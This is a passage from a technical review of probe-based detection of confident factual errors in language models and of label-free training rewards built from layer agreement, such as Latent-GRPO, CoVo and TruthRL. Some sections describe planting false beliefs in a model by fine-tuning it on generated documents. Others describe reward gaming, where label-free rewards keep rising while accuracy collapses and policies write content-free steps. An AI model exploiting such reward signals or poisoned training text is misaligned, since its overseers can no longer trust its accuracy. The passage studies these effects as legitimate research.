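A better probe might also find more signal. The probe on the person's name uses a hidden state computed before the model answers, so it can't assess the answer. The best probe used the last layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues got a large improvement from probing the words of the answer itself. Even the last-layer probe did better than guessing, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72, so the hidden states contained some information that distinguished true from false recall, though too little to rely on.

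The models were small (7 and 8 billion parameters), and the questions covered only four kinds of fact. Mistral-7B's results were similar to LLaMA's, and its best probe had an AUROC of 0.63 on associated errors.

### Confident errors despite knowing the answer

Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland. When the prompt told it to be truthful and "meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox". This example comes from Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, who classify errors by whether the model can answer the question correctly under another prompt and whether it is certain of its wrong answer:

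| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Can answer correctly | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Cannot answer correctly | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Researchers tested whether a model knew an answer by asking each question six times with a simple prompt, once with greedy decoding and five times with random sampling. They counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six replies were right. They then asked the known questions again with other prompts, including realistic requests for help and instructions to be truthful. About 4% to 14% of these new answers were wrong, depending on the model, dataset and type of prompt.

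The three measures of certainty were the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most probable token's, and semantic entropy. The threshold for each measure was the value that best separated right from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of both. With the natural mix, in which errors are rare, the threshold would have been lower and more errors would have counted as certain.

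Even with the stricter threshold, the models were certain in 9% to 43% of their errors on known questions. The share depended heavily on how certainty was measured. For the base Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, it was 20% by semantic entropy and 42% by the gap in probability. That model answered about 9% of the known questions incorrectly under realistic prompts, so confident errors affected roughly 2% to 4% of the questions it could answer.

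*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found a similar range of 10% to 40% with only two prompts, one written in a child's voice and one containing deliberate mistakes. The two prompts shared more confident errors than chance would explain. For Llama on TriviaQA, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

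Newer training methods and larger models didn't eliminate confident errors. The base version of Mistral-7B assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about a fifth of its errors, while the instruction-tuned version assigned at least 0.9 to about a fifth of its own. Gemma-2-27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9B version, and sometimes slightly more so.

The *HACK* experiments also provide some evidence that the correct answer remains available inside the model. The researchers shifted hidden states in the direction from wrong answers to right ones, without adding facts. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% on unknown ones.

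Cheang and colleagues did not test whether their models could answer correctly under another prompt, so it is unclear whether a model that makes an associated error knows the correct fact. If it does, a reward could help the model use that fact.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) used a looser test of knowledge. It counted an error as recoverable if rephrasing the question, changing the instructions or changing the sampling settings produced the right answer even once. On TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 62% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were recoverable, and 36% were wrong every time. A single success among many attempts may be luck, so the 62% probably overstates what the models know.

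When some of the prompts allowed the model to say "I don't know", the share of persistent errors fell from 36% to 4%, and the share of answers classed as expressing uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. On average, seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining persistent errors, compared with 36% of recoverable errors. Signals from hidden states caught more persistent errors than signals from the wording did. These miss rates don't account for false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

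### When the training text is wrong or out of date

A signal drawn only from the model also depends on the model's training text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that text repeats an error. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that supported a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One set of documents, for example, gave 450°F instead of 350°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes.

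After fine-tuning on a plausible falsehood, the model's hidden states for it often came to resemble those for true statements, as measured by linear probes. The model usually kept asserting the claim even when the prompt warned that its fine-tuning had included something false. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were easier to make the model give up, and their hidden states were distinct from those for true statements. An internal signal might therefore catch a repeated error that conflicts with much of what the model has learned, but would probably miss a plausible one. Errors on the web usually have less one-sided support than these fine-tuned falsehoods did.

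A model can also learn to make confident errors from text that contains no false statements. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and trained small models on descriptions of some of them. They varied the probability $\rho$ that a person's surname determined a fact such as their birth city. Some detectors worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but most did badly when it was 0.9. A model that has learned the surname rule can apply it confidently to a person it has never read about. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not make the models better at refusing questions about unknown people.

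The same researchers found a similar pattern in larger models. They sorted SimpleQA questions by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear together in Wikipedia articles. On the questions where this overlap was greatest, most detectors, including linear probes, did little better than chance for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. With GPT-5, where the researchers could study only the answers, self-rated confidence and consistency both rose with the overlap.

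Common misconceptions are a different case, because the training text usually also includes corrections. A signal that tracks how often people repeat a claim will favour the misconception. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) acknowledges that truth probes may pick up how widely people hold a belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes trained on true and false statements detect the model's judgement, which can be wrong.

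A popular belief and the truth can look different inside a model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used statements that people believed in past eras and found that a probe for what people of the time believed pointed almost at right angles to the probe for truth. Labels can help a signal use such differences. In PARALLAX, for example, the labelled probe clearly outperformed the label-free signals on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions.

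Outdated facts set a stricter limit. Suppose a model finished training in 2024 and a country changed its president in 2025. The model's weights stay the same, so any internal signal gives the old president's name the same score as before, even though that answer is now wrong. A probe trained on labelled examples could learn that questions about current office-holders are risky, but no method of reading the model's internals could identify the new president, because the model never encountered that person in the role.

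### Detectors that do better

Some labelled probes do considerably better on confident errors than those of Cheang and colleagues. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors where the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning. On SciQ, large Qwen and Llama models made these errors about as often as small ones, or slightly more often, but made far fewer errors that varied between samples. In a 2026 chart-reading test by Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, Google's Gemini, in its Fast mode, gave every symbol the same label on 96% of charts whose symbols all pointed the same way, but got only 43% of symbols right overall.

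Tan and colleagues compared several detectors on both types of error. The AUROCs below cover four models and two datasets:

| Signal | Same error every time | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| The model's own true-or-false judgement | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on another dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
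| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy is bound to fail in the first column, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for having no variation in meaning. Their probes also did worse on these errors but remained useful. These probes may have outperformed those of Cheang and colleagues because Tan and colleagues used a small neural network and chose the best layer for it. The errors may also have been easier to detect, because a model can repeat a wrong answer without having a strong association with the subject.

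The second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that comparing a model's written answers with those of a second model improved detection even when the second model was weaker. The comparison is less likely to help with misconceptions that both models have learned from similar text.

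It also means the signal no longer comes only from the model in training. In one test, Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to check answers by Qwen2.5-7B. The best combination gave all the weight to the larger model and none to the smaller model's hidden states.

The strongest evidence that a model's hidden states carry information about errors beyond what its output provides comes from financial questions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three models to calculate figures from excerpts of company filings. He classed an answer as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it, and 15% to 23% of the confident answers on the FinQA dataset were wrong. A linear probe trained on labelled data separated right from wrong confident answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best single output signal. A trained combination of output signals did little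 better, at 0.54 to 0.65.

Hidden states can add very little to a strong set of output signals. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined several output signals on two cybersecurity tasks. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by at most 0.004 on an open-ended task, where the combined signals were already close to perfect, and by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. These figures cover all errors, so the benefit could be larger for confident ones.

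The probes in *Confidently Wrong* mostly deal with mistakes in calculation and in selecting figures from a document, rather than false memories. Training a probe on one of the two financial datasets and testing it on the other reduced its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. Even a probe on an untrained, randomly initialised model reached an AUROC of 0.63 on a sample of all answers, presumably from surface features of the text.

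Probes also have an advantage on general knowledge, though a smaller one. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tested ways to make models withhold confident wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. Probes did better than methods based on prompts or certainty. Results improved further when confident errors made up 65% of the probe's training examples, and this probe beat existing methods by 1 to 5 points.

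Much of the advantage on financial questions would not help GRPO, which compares answers to the same question. Wang also trained a probe on the hidden state just before the answer began, and it scored 0.70 to 0.73 among confident answers on FinQA. Including the answer added only 0.003 to 0.04, so most of the signal reflected which questions the model tends to get wrong.

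## How could agreement be turned into a reward?

A training program can turn layer agreement into a reward by scoring several answers to the same question on how well the layers agree, then making the higher-scoring answers more probable. The choices made at each step affect what the model learns, but none guarantees that the higher-scoring answers are true.

### From an answer to an advantage

When a model answers a question with a paragraph about someone's life, the trainer first has to choose which tokens to score, so that filler doesn't outweigh the facts. Prasad and colleagues find the checkable claims with a probe trained on examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked. A label-free method could do the same, because marking a claim doesn't require knowing whether it is true. For a short answer, the trainer can score just the name, date or number.

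The next step is to extract the hidden states. A layer's prediction for a word comes from the hidden state at the token before it. A probe can instead read the state at the word itself, as Orgad and colleagues did. Confusing the two positions would give plausible but meaningless scores.

One way to extend internal consistency to a whole answer $y$ is to average it over the chosen tokens $C$ and a chosen set of middle layers $M$:

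$$a(y)=\frac{1}{|C|\,|M|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{\ell\in M}\mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_c^{\,\ell}=y_c\}$$

Here $y_c$ is the token the policy wrote at position $c$, and $\hat{y}_c^{\,\ell}$ is the top prediction of layer $\ell$ for that position. The original score compares each layer with the final layer's prediction, which doesn't work for sampled answers. If two answers are identical until one says "Canberra" and the other "Sydney", the hidden states before that word are also identical, so comparing layers only with each other would give both words the same score.

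If the reward is the average of the claim scores, a model can raise it by adding easy claims. An answer with four claims at 0.9 and one at 0.2 scores 0.76. Adding five more claims at 0.9 raises this to 0.83, although the weak claim is still there. Using the lowest claim score instead would prevent this, but noise in a single claim's score could then determine the whole reward.

GRPO then compares the scores within the group. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia four times, each time after a different opening sentence:

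| Answer | Agreement | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.9 | +0.94 |
| Sydney | 0.9 | +0.94 |
| Canberra (true) | 0.6 | −0.47 |
| Melbourne | 0.4 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.21. The update makes "Sydney" more probable and "Canberra" less probable, even though "Canberra" is the correct answer.

A reward that ranks the true answer first may still reinforce a false answer more. If "Canberra" had scored 0.95, its advantage would be about +0.72, but the two "Sydney" answers would still get +0.50 each, or +1.00 together, because "Melbourne" lowers the mean. Later rounds could correct this only if "Canberra" kept its lead and the model kept sampling it.

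In the final step, the update, GRPO normally applies an answer's advantage to all its tokens, so a paragraph with nine true claims and one false one becomes more or less probable as a whole. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) instead gives each sentence of the reasoning its own reward and applies it to that sentence's tokens. An agreement reward could do the same for each claim.

### Adding, multiplying or subtracting

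A high agreement score doesn't mean that an answer is useful, so a trainer would normally combine it with other scores.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses addition. Its reward is 1 for a final answer that matches the known one and 0 otherwise, plus a score for the factual accuracy of the reasoning steps. *HaWMPO* (2026), a method for training robots, uses multiplication. It estimates how far a simulated action departs from reality, which it calls the hallucination score $H$, and reduces the ordinary reward $R$ accordingly:

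$$\hat{R} = (1-\alpha H)\,R$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $H = 0.8$, a reward of 1 becomes 0.6.

For text, let $q$ be a score for usefulness and $a$ the agreement score. They can be added, as $q + \lambda a$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of agreement, or multiplied, as $q \times a$. The two methods differ most when every answer in a group is useless and has a $q$ of 0. Multiplication then gives every answer a reward of 0, so the group provides no training signal. With addition, only agreement varies, and GRPO divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation, which cancels $\lambda$. A weight of 0.01 would therefore produce the same advantages as a weight of 1. A small weight limits the influence of agreement only in groups where usefulness also varies.

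If the other score can be negative, multiplying it by agreement would make training favour disagreement among bad answers. A bad answer with a score of −1 would get −0.9 if its agreement were 0.9, but only −0.4 if its agreement were 0.4. *HaWMPO* avoids a similar problem by applying its reduction to steps that seem successful.

Subtracting a penalty of $\lambda(1-a)$ for disagreement is equivalent to adding $\lambda a$, because the two differ only by a constant, which GRPO cancels. A penalty has a different effect if it applies only below a threshold. For example, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for answers with agreement under 0.5 would discourage those answers without favouring an agreement of 0.9 over 0.7.

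A penalty can also target empty text. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* gives a sentence +1 if a checking model finds it faithful to the supplied text and −1 if not. With this reward, the policy began writing steps that were correct but added no information, so the method also penalises such steps. An agreement reward would probably need a similar safeguard, because predictions of stock phrases and filler tend to settle in early layers. Prasad and colleagues multiply by a rating for substance, which serves much the same purpose.

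### Which side moves?

Training can increase agreement between the middle layers and the answer by changing either one to match the other, and the reward is the same in both cases.

Suppose the inner layers and the answer agree on 700 of 1,000 questions and differ on the other 300. The table counts correct answers before training and after each kind of change:

| Before training | Questions | Correct before | Correct if answers follow layers | Correct if layers follow answers |
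|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, both right | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Agree, both wrong | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differ, inner layers right | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Differ, answer right | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Differ, neither right | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 590 | 620 | 590 |

Accuracy rises from 59% to 62% if training changes the answers to match the inner layers, but stays at 59% if it changes the layers to match the answers. Agreement reaches 100% either way, so someone watching only the reward couldn't tell which had happened. In both cases, the model is also rewarded for the 200 errors that the answers and layers share. Choosing the right side of every disagreement would raise accuracy to 71%, but that would require knowing which side was right.

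Whether the layers can move depends on whose hidden states the trainer scores. If they come from the policy itself, the reward depends on the parameters $\theta$ that training is changing. The gradient of the expected reward then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\right]$$

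The left part changes which answers the model gives, and the right part changes the hidden states so that the same answers score higher. GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number and uses only the left part, so it doesn't directly train the layers to agree. But each update changes weights throughout the model, so making "Sydney" more probable may also make the middle layers predict "Sydney", which would raise that answer's agreement score in the next round.

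With a frozen copy of the original model, the right part is zero because training can't change the copy's layers. Any increase in agreement must therefore come from changes in the policy's text. In the example, following the inner layers would still give 62% at best.

The formula for $a(y)$ works with either source of hidden states, but with a frozen copy it has to compare the copy's layers with the word the policy wrote. Comparing the copy's middle layers with its final layer would only measure how much the copy's layers agree with each other. If the policy wrote "Canberra" and every layer of the copy predicted "Sydney", that comparison would give "Canberra" a high score.

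Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, compute the score from the policy's own hidden states. The policy already produces these while writing, so using them adds almost no computation. Because the score is recalculated for each group of answers, it adapts as the representations shift during training. A trained probe can't adapt this way because it was fitted to the original model's representations, which is one reason to run probes on a frozen copy, as Prasad and colleagues do.

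Scoring with a frozen copy of the model normally requires an extra pass over every answer. But the usual drift penalty already runs each answer through a frozen reference model, so if that reference is the original model, a trainer could collect the hidden states during the same pass. A less obvious drawback is that the copy's knowledge and tendencies stay fixed while the policy changes, so it may have to score kinds of text that it would never have generated.

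### What should "I don't know" earn?

On questions where neither the inner layers nor the answer is right, the best response is often "I don't know." *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Computing this reward requires a known correct answer to every training question.

They compared the three-valued reward with a two-valued one that gives −1 both for wrong answers and for abstaining. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". The two-valued reward scores both −1, so neither becomes more probable. The three-valued reward scores them −1 and 0, which gives them advantages of −1 and +1, so the model learns to abstain. If the other answer were correct, abstaining would have an advantage of −1 and become less probable.

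Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages when the model had to answer without any retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

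With the two-valued reward, the model became more accurate but also stated more falsehoods, because it stopped abstaining. The three-valued reward replaced more than half of the model's wrong answers with abstentions, while the number of correct answers fell very slightly. With retrieved documents, correct answers on CRAG rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

The reward for abstaining determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average. Abstaining earns more if its reward $v$ is above that, which means that

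$$p < \frac{1+v}{2}$$

Wei and colleagues tried three values of $v$ on CRAG, with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Abstaining pays if the chance of being right is below | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

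They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But their main measure, in the last column, also scores abstaining as 0, which favors the model trained with that value. If each abstention counted as half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would beat the model trained with 0 by about 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward for abstaining depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which differs between a pub quiz and a question about drug doses.

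GRPO also makes these thresholds less precise. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, or only abstentions and correct answers, dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages whether abstaining earns −0.5, 0 or +0.5. The exact value matters only in groups that contain all three outcomes.

An agreement score can't supply these values. Applied to the words "I don't know", it would measure how early the layers settle on a stock phrase, which has little to do with whether abstaining is the right choice. A trainer could instead give every abstention a fixed score of, say, 0.7. In the example about Australia, both "Sydney" answers would then score higher than abstaining, and "Canberra" would score lower. To choose the fixed score sensibly, the trainer would need to know how often answers with a given level of agreement are right, which takes labelled questions.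 Even with a perfectly calibrated score, someone would still have to decide how harmful a wrong answer is.

Wei and colleagues also tested a reward based on what the model knew before training. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, and if none was right, they marked the question as unknown and rewarded abstaining on it with +1. This did slightly worse than the plain three-valued reward, averaging 23.2 instead of 25.6 on correct minus wrong answers. They suggest that the measurement went out of date as the model changed. Scores from a frozen copy of the model could go out of date in the same way.

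### Comparing answers by their hidden states

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to use layer agreement as a training reward and measure factual accuracy. The nearest work on factual accuracy uses other internal signals, such as the probes of Prasad and colleagues and the attention signals in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*. Some label-free rewards are closer in form to layer agreement, but researchers have tested them mainly on mathematics and other reasoning tasks.

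One of these is Latent-GRPO, the method in *Silence the Judge*. It compares answers with each other instead of comparing layers. For each of eight answers to a question, it takes the last layer's hidden state at the final token and scales it to length one, giving $\tilde{h}_i$. It then finds the centre $\mu$ of the group. The starting point is the plain average, and each of five rounds recalculates it with weights that shrink as an answer's distance $d_i$ from the centre grows:

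$$w_i \propto e^{-d_i^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad R_i = -\lVert \tilde{h}_i - \mu \rVert$$

The spread of the distances sets $\sigma$. The reward $R_i$ is highest for the answer closest to the centre. The method also rescales each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1, but this has almost no effect because GRPO standardises them anyway.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues call $\mu$ a "truth centroid" because, they argue, correct solutions cluster together while incorrect ones scatter. In their main illustration, 1,000 solutions to a school mathematics problem included 913 correct and 34 incorrect ones. The correct solutions were on average 0.249 from the centre, and the incorrect ones 1.029. But when 91% of the solutions are correct, the centre will almost certainly lie among them. In Orgad and colleagues' example of the Welsh town, 29 of 30 answers were wrong in the same way, so the centre would probably lie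 among the wrong answers.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on school problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and a mixed set of reasoning questions (Open-Platypus). These are the accuracies on GSM8K:

| Reward | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 53.5% | 64.2% | 72.1% |
| Comparison with the known answer | 58.4% | 71.6% | 79.9% |
| Latent-GRPO | 61.3% | 73.9% | 82.3% |

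Surprisingly, a label-free reward beat training on known answers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute this to its continuous scores, which carry more information than a 0 or a 1. A simpler explanation may be that some of the comparison runs were faulty. On MATH, training on known answers gave the 1.7B model 42.1%, well below the 0.6B model's 55.6%. The comparison also leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show whether training helped.

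A separate test on five benchmarks does include them. The average score rose from 78.5 to 81.9 for the 4B model and from 59.1 to 61.6 for the 1.7B model, but fell from 39.5 to 37.2 for the 0.6B model. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, comes closest to measuring factual accuracy. The 4B model's MMLU score rose from 83.7 to 88.5, while the 0.6B model's fell from 52.8 to 49.9. Wrong answers can vary much less on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, and the researchers say they have not yet explored open-ended writing.

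Latent-GRPO took about half as long to train as the version with GPT-4o, partly because the experimenters limited GPT-4o to two requests per second. Latent-GRPO took about as long as training with answers checked against known ones.

*Right Makes Might* (2026) uses labels in a related reward. It also rewards similar hidden states at a chosen position, but only among answers already known to be correct, so a large cluster of identical errors can't draw other answers toward it.

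### Reasoning that keeps pointing to its own answer

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoVo, a reward that counts how many unfinished pieces of written reasoning lead to the final answer. It looks much like internal consistency, but it isn't an internal signal in the sense used here, because its intermediate states are text, not layers, and it uses only the model's output probabilities.

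Suppose a model solves a problem several times and reaches three different answers. CoVo cuts each solution into steps. After each step, it measures how probable the model finds each of the three answers, given the reasoning so far. The distance from the reasoning $s_i$ to an answer $y$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$d(s_i,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j\,|\,s_i,y_{<j})$$

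Consistency is the share of the $T$ states at which the solution's own answer is the closest. Volatility is the number of the last state at which another answer is closer, divided by $T$. If a solution has ten states, numbered from 0, and another answer is closer only at states 0 and 3, its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.3.

The simple version of the reward subtracts volatility from consistency and averages the result over all solutions with the same final answer. A rare answer can therefore beat a common one if its reasoning points to it more steadily, which is impossible with majority voting. The main version turns each solution into a vector whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. The reward for the $G$ solutions that share an answer is

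$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G} \text{Con}_i\,(\cos \text{Vol}_i,\ \sin \text{Vol}_i)\right\rVert$$

Zhang, Yao and colleagues prefer this version because outliers affect it less, but in this version volatility matters only if it differs between solutions with the same answer. If two such solutions both have a consistency of 0.5, the reward is 0.5 whether their volatilities are both 0.1 or both 0.9. Since volatility can't exceed 1, differences in it can reduce the reward by at most about 12%, so in practice the reward mostly measures consistency.

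The method adds a "curiosity" reward for less predictable steps, because it can't compare answers if the model always gives the same one. This reward was harmful on its own. With only the curiosity reward, Llama-3.2-3B scored 46.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 51.2% for the full method.

Correct and incorrect solutions differed greatly in consistency, with averages of 0.82 and 0.24 on MMLU. The researchers trained three models on mathematics questions without using the answers. These are some of the results:

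| Model and test | Before training | GRPO on known answers | Majority vote as reward | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 47.0% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CommonsenseQA | 71.2% | 74.2% | 74.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 63.6% | 67.4% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, CommonsenseQA | 73.6% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 76.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% |
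| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 81.3% | 82.9% | 81.9% | 82.8% |

CoVo roughly matched training on known answers. Its lead over majority voting on MATH-500 was only one or two problems out of 500, so most of the improvement didn't require looking at the intermediate reasoning.

The improvement on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, is encouraging because the training questions were all mathematical. But consistency would probably be a poor guide to the accuracy of facts that a model recalls in one step. If the model already assigns the highest probability to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia before it starts reasoning, a solution ending in "Sydney" begins in a state that matches its final answer, and later states will probably match too.

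### Rewarding movement between layers

Hajrullahu (2025), in *Learning from Within*, a master's thesis from Munich, comes closest to a reward based on layers. It measures how much the hidden state changes on its way through the model. With $H_\ell$ as the average hidden state of the answer's tokens at layer $\ell$, the score adds the average size of two quantities:

$$\Delta^{(1)}_\ell = H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell, \qquad \Delta^{(2)}_\ell = H_{\ell+1}-2H_\ell+H_{\ell-1}$$

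The left quantity is the movement from one layer to the next, and the right is how much that movement changes. The method divides both by the straight-line distance between the first and last hidden states, so a winding route scores higher than a direct one.

This reward favours change between layers, so it is closer to the opposite of an agreement reward. The findings of Chen, Peng and colleagues on "deep-thinking" tokens fit the idea that more change can be a good sign.

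Hajrullahu first checked whether the score predicts correctness. He trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 12,000 mathematics problems. The reward was 90% accuracy and 10% correct formatting, and he recorded the hidden-state score without including it in the reward. After 23 steps, the score's AUROC was 0.72, 0.62 and 0.78 for the three sizes, respectively. These figures pool answers to 512 different problems, so they could partly reflect differences in difficulty between problems.

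He then used the score as the only reward. It rose steadily during training, while accuracy collapsed:

| Model | Test | Before training | Accuracy and format reward | Hidden-state reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Math12k | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GSM8K, flexible marking | 58% | 60% | 53% |
| 3B | Math12k | 64% | 70% | 0% |
| 3B | GSM8K, flexible marking | 61% | 59% | 13% |
| 7B | Math12k | 73% | 80% | 4% |
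| 7B | GSM8K, flexible marking | 77% | 82% | 76% |

The zero scores on Math12k exaggerate the damage, because the marking program counts an answer only if it appears in a special box, and the hidden-state reward did nothing to keep the models using that box. On GSM8K, where flexible marking accepts a correct number in other formats, the 7B model lost only one point. The 3B model did lose most of its ability, falling from 61% to 13%. Hajrullahu stopped the runs for the two smaller models after 55 and 115 of the planned 345 steps because they showed no sign of improving.

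The weak penalty for drifting from the original model may have contributed to the collapse. Its weight was 0.01, a tenth of the weight in the Latent-GRPO experiments. Hajrullahu suggests combining the hidden-state score with a reward for correct answers, or using only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, but did not test either.

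## Why can rewarding agreement strengthen false answers?

An agreement reward makes an answer more probable when the model's internal signals support it, even if the answer is false. Researchers call this sharpening, because it concentrates probability on answers the model already favoured. They have studied it mainly with rewards based on votes or output confidence.

### How sharpening works

Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has a known best solution. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the policy that best balances the two is

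$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the reward is 1 for the answer that the model favours and 0 for all others. The factor for the favoured answer is $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the favoured answer is correct and starts at 60%, it ends at

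$$\frac{0.6 \times 7.4}{0.6 \times 7.4 + 0.4} \approx 0.92$$

If the correct answer starts at 40% and a false one at 60%, the false answer rises to 92% and the correct one falls to 8%. The table shows the overall effect if 70% of questions are of the first kind:

| The model favours | Share of questions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 70% | 60% | 92% |
| A false answer | 30% | 40% | 8% |
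| All questions | 100% | 54% | 67% |

Average accuracy rises by 13 points, which would look like a success on a benchmark. But on 30% of the questions, accuracy falls from 40% to about 8%. The model also repeats the false answer so consistently that asking again would no longer reveal any uncertainty.

Accuracy in this example can't exceed 70%, however weak the penalty, because the model's favoured answer was correct on only 70% of questions before training. Sampling many answers to each question and taking the most common one would reach the same 70% without training. Sharpening avoids the extra sampling, but it doesn't find any new correct answers.

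A penalty of the usual size would barely limit this. With the weight of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the factor would be $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. GRPO rescales rewards, so the exact figure would differ, but the probability of the favoured answer would still end up close to 100%.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Real training partly follows this pattern. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies label-free rewards that come from the model itself. It divides these into rewards for confidence and rewards for agreement among several sampled answers. The second group includes majority voting and CoVo.

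Their main theorem, on majority voting, applies the formula above in rounds, each starting from the latest policy instead of the original model. In the example, a second full round would raise the favoured answer from 92% to about 99%. Actual updates move the model only part of the way to the formula's result, but if each one raises the probability of the most common answer, and that answer never changes, the model ends up giving it every time. The researchers extend the analysis to the other rewards and conclude that they all sharpen the model's initial preferences.

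The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training on known answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the drift penalty and the number of answers per question across five rewards, and nearly every setting eventually failed. Even the most stable combination collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

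Sharpening alone doesn't explain this fall. In the worked example, accuracy climbs towards 70% and stays there, and the theorem also implies a plateau because it assumes that the most common answer never changes. For accuracy to collapse, the model must start giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right. That can happen if updates on some questions change the answers to others, or if the model learns to produce a kind of text that scores well whatever the question is.

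The second possibility clearly occurred with some of the rewards:

| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
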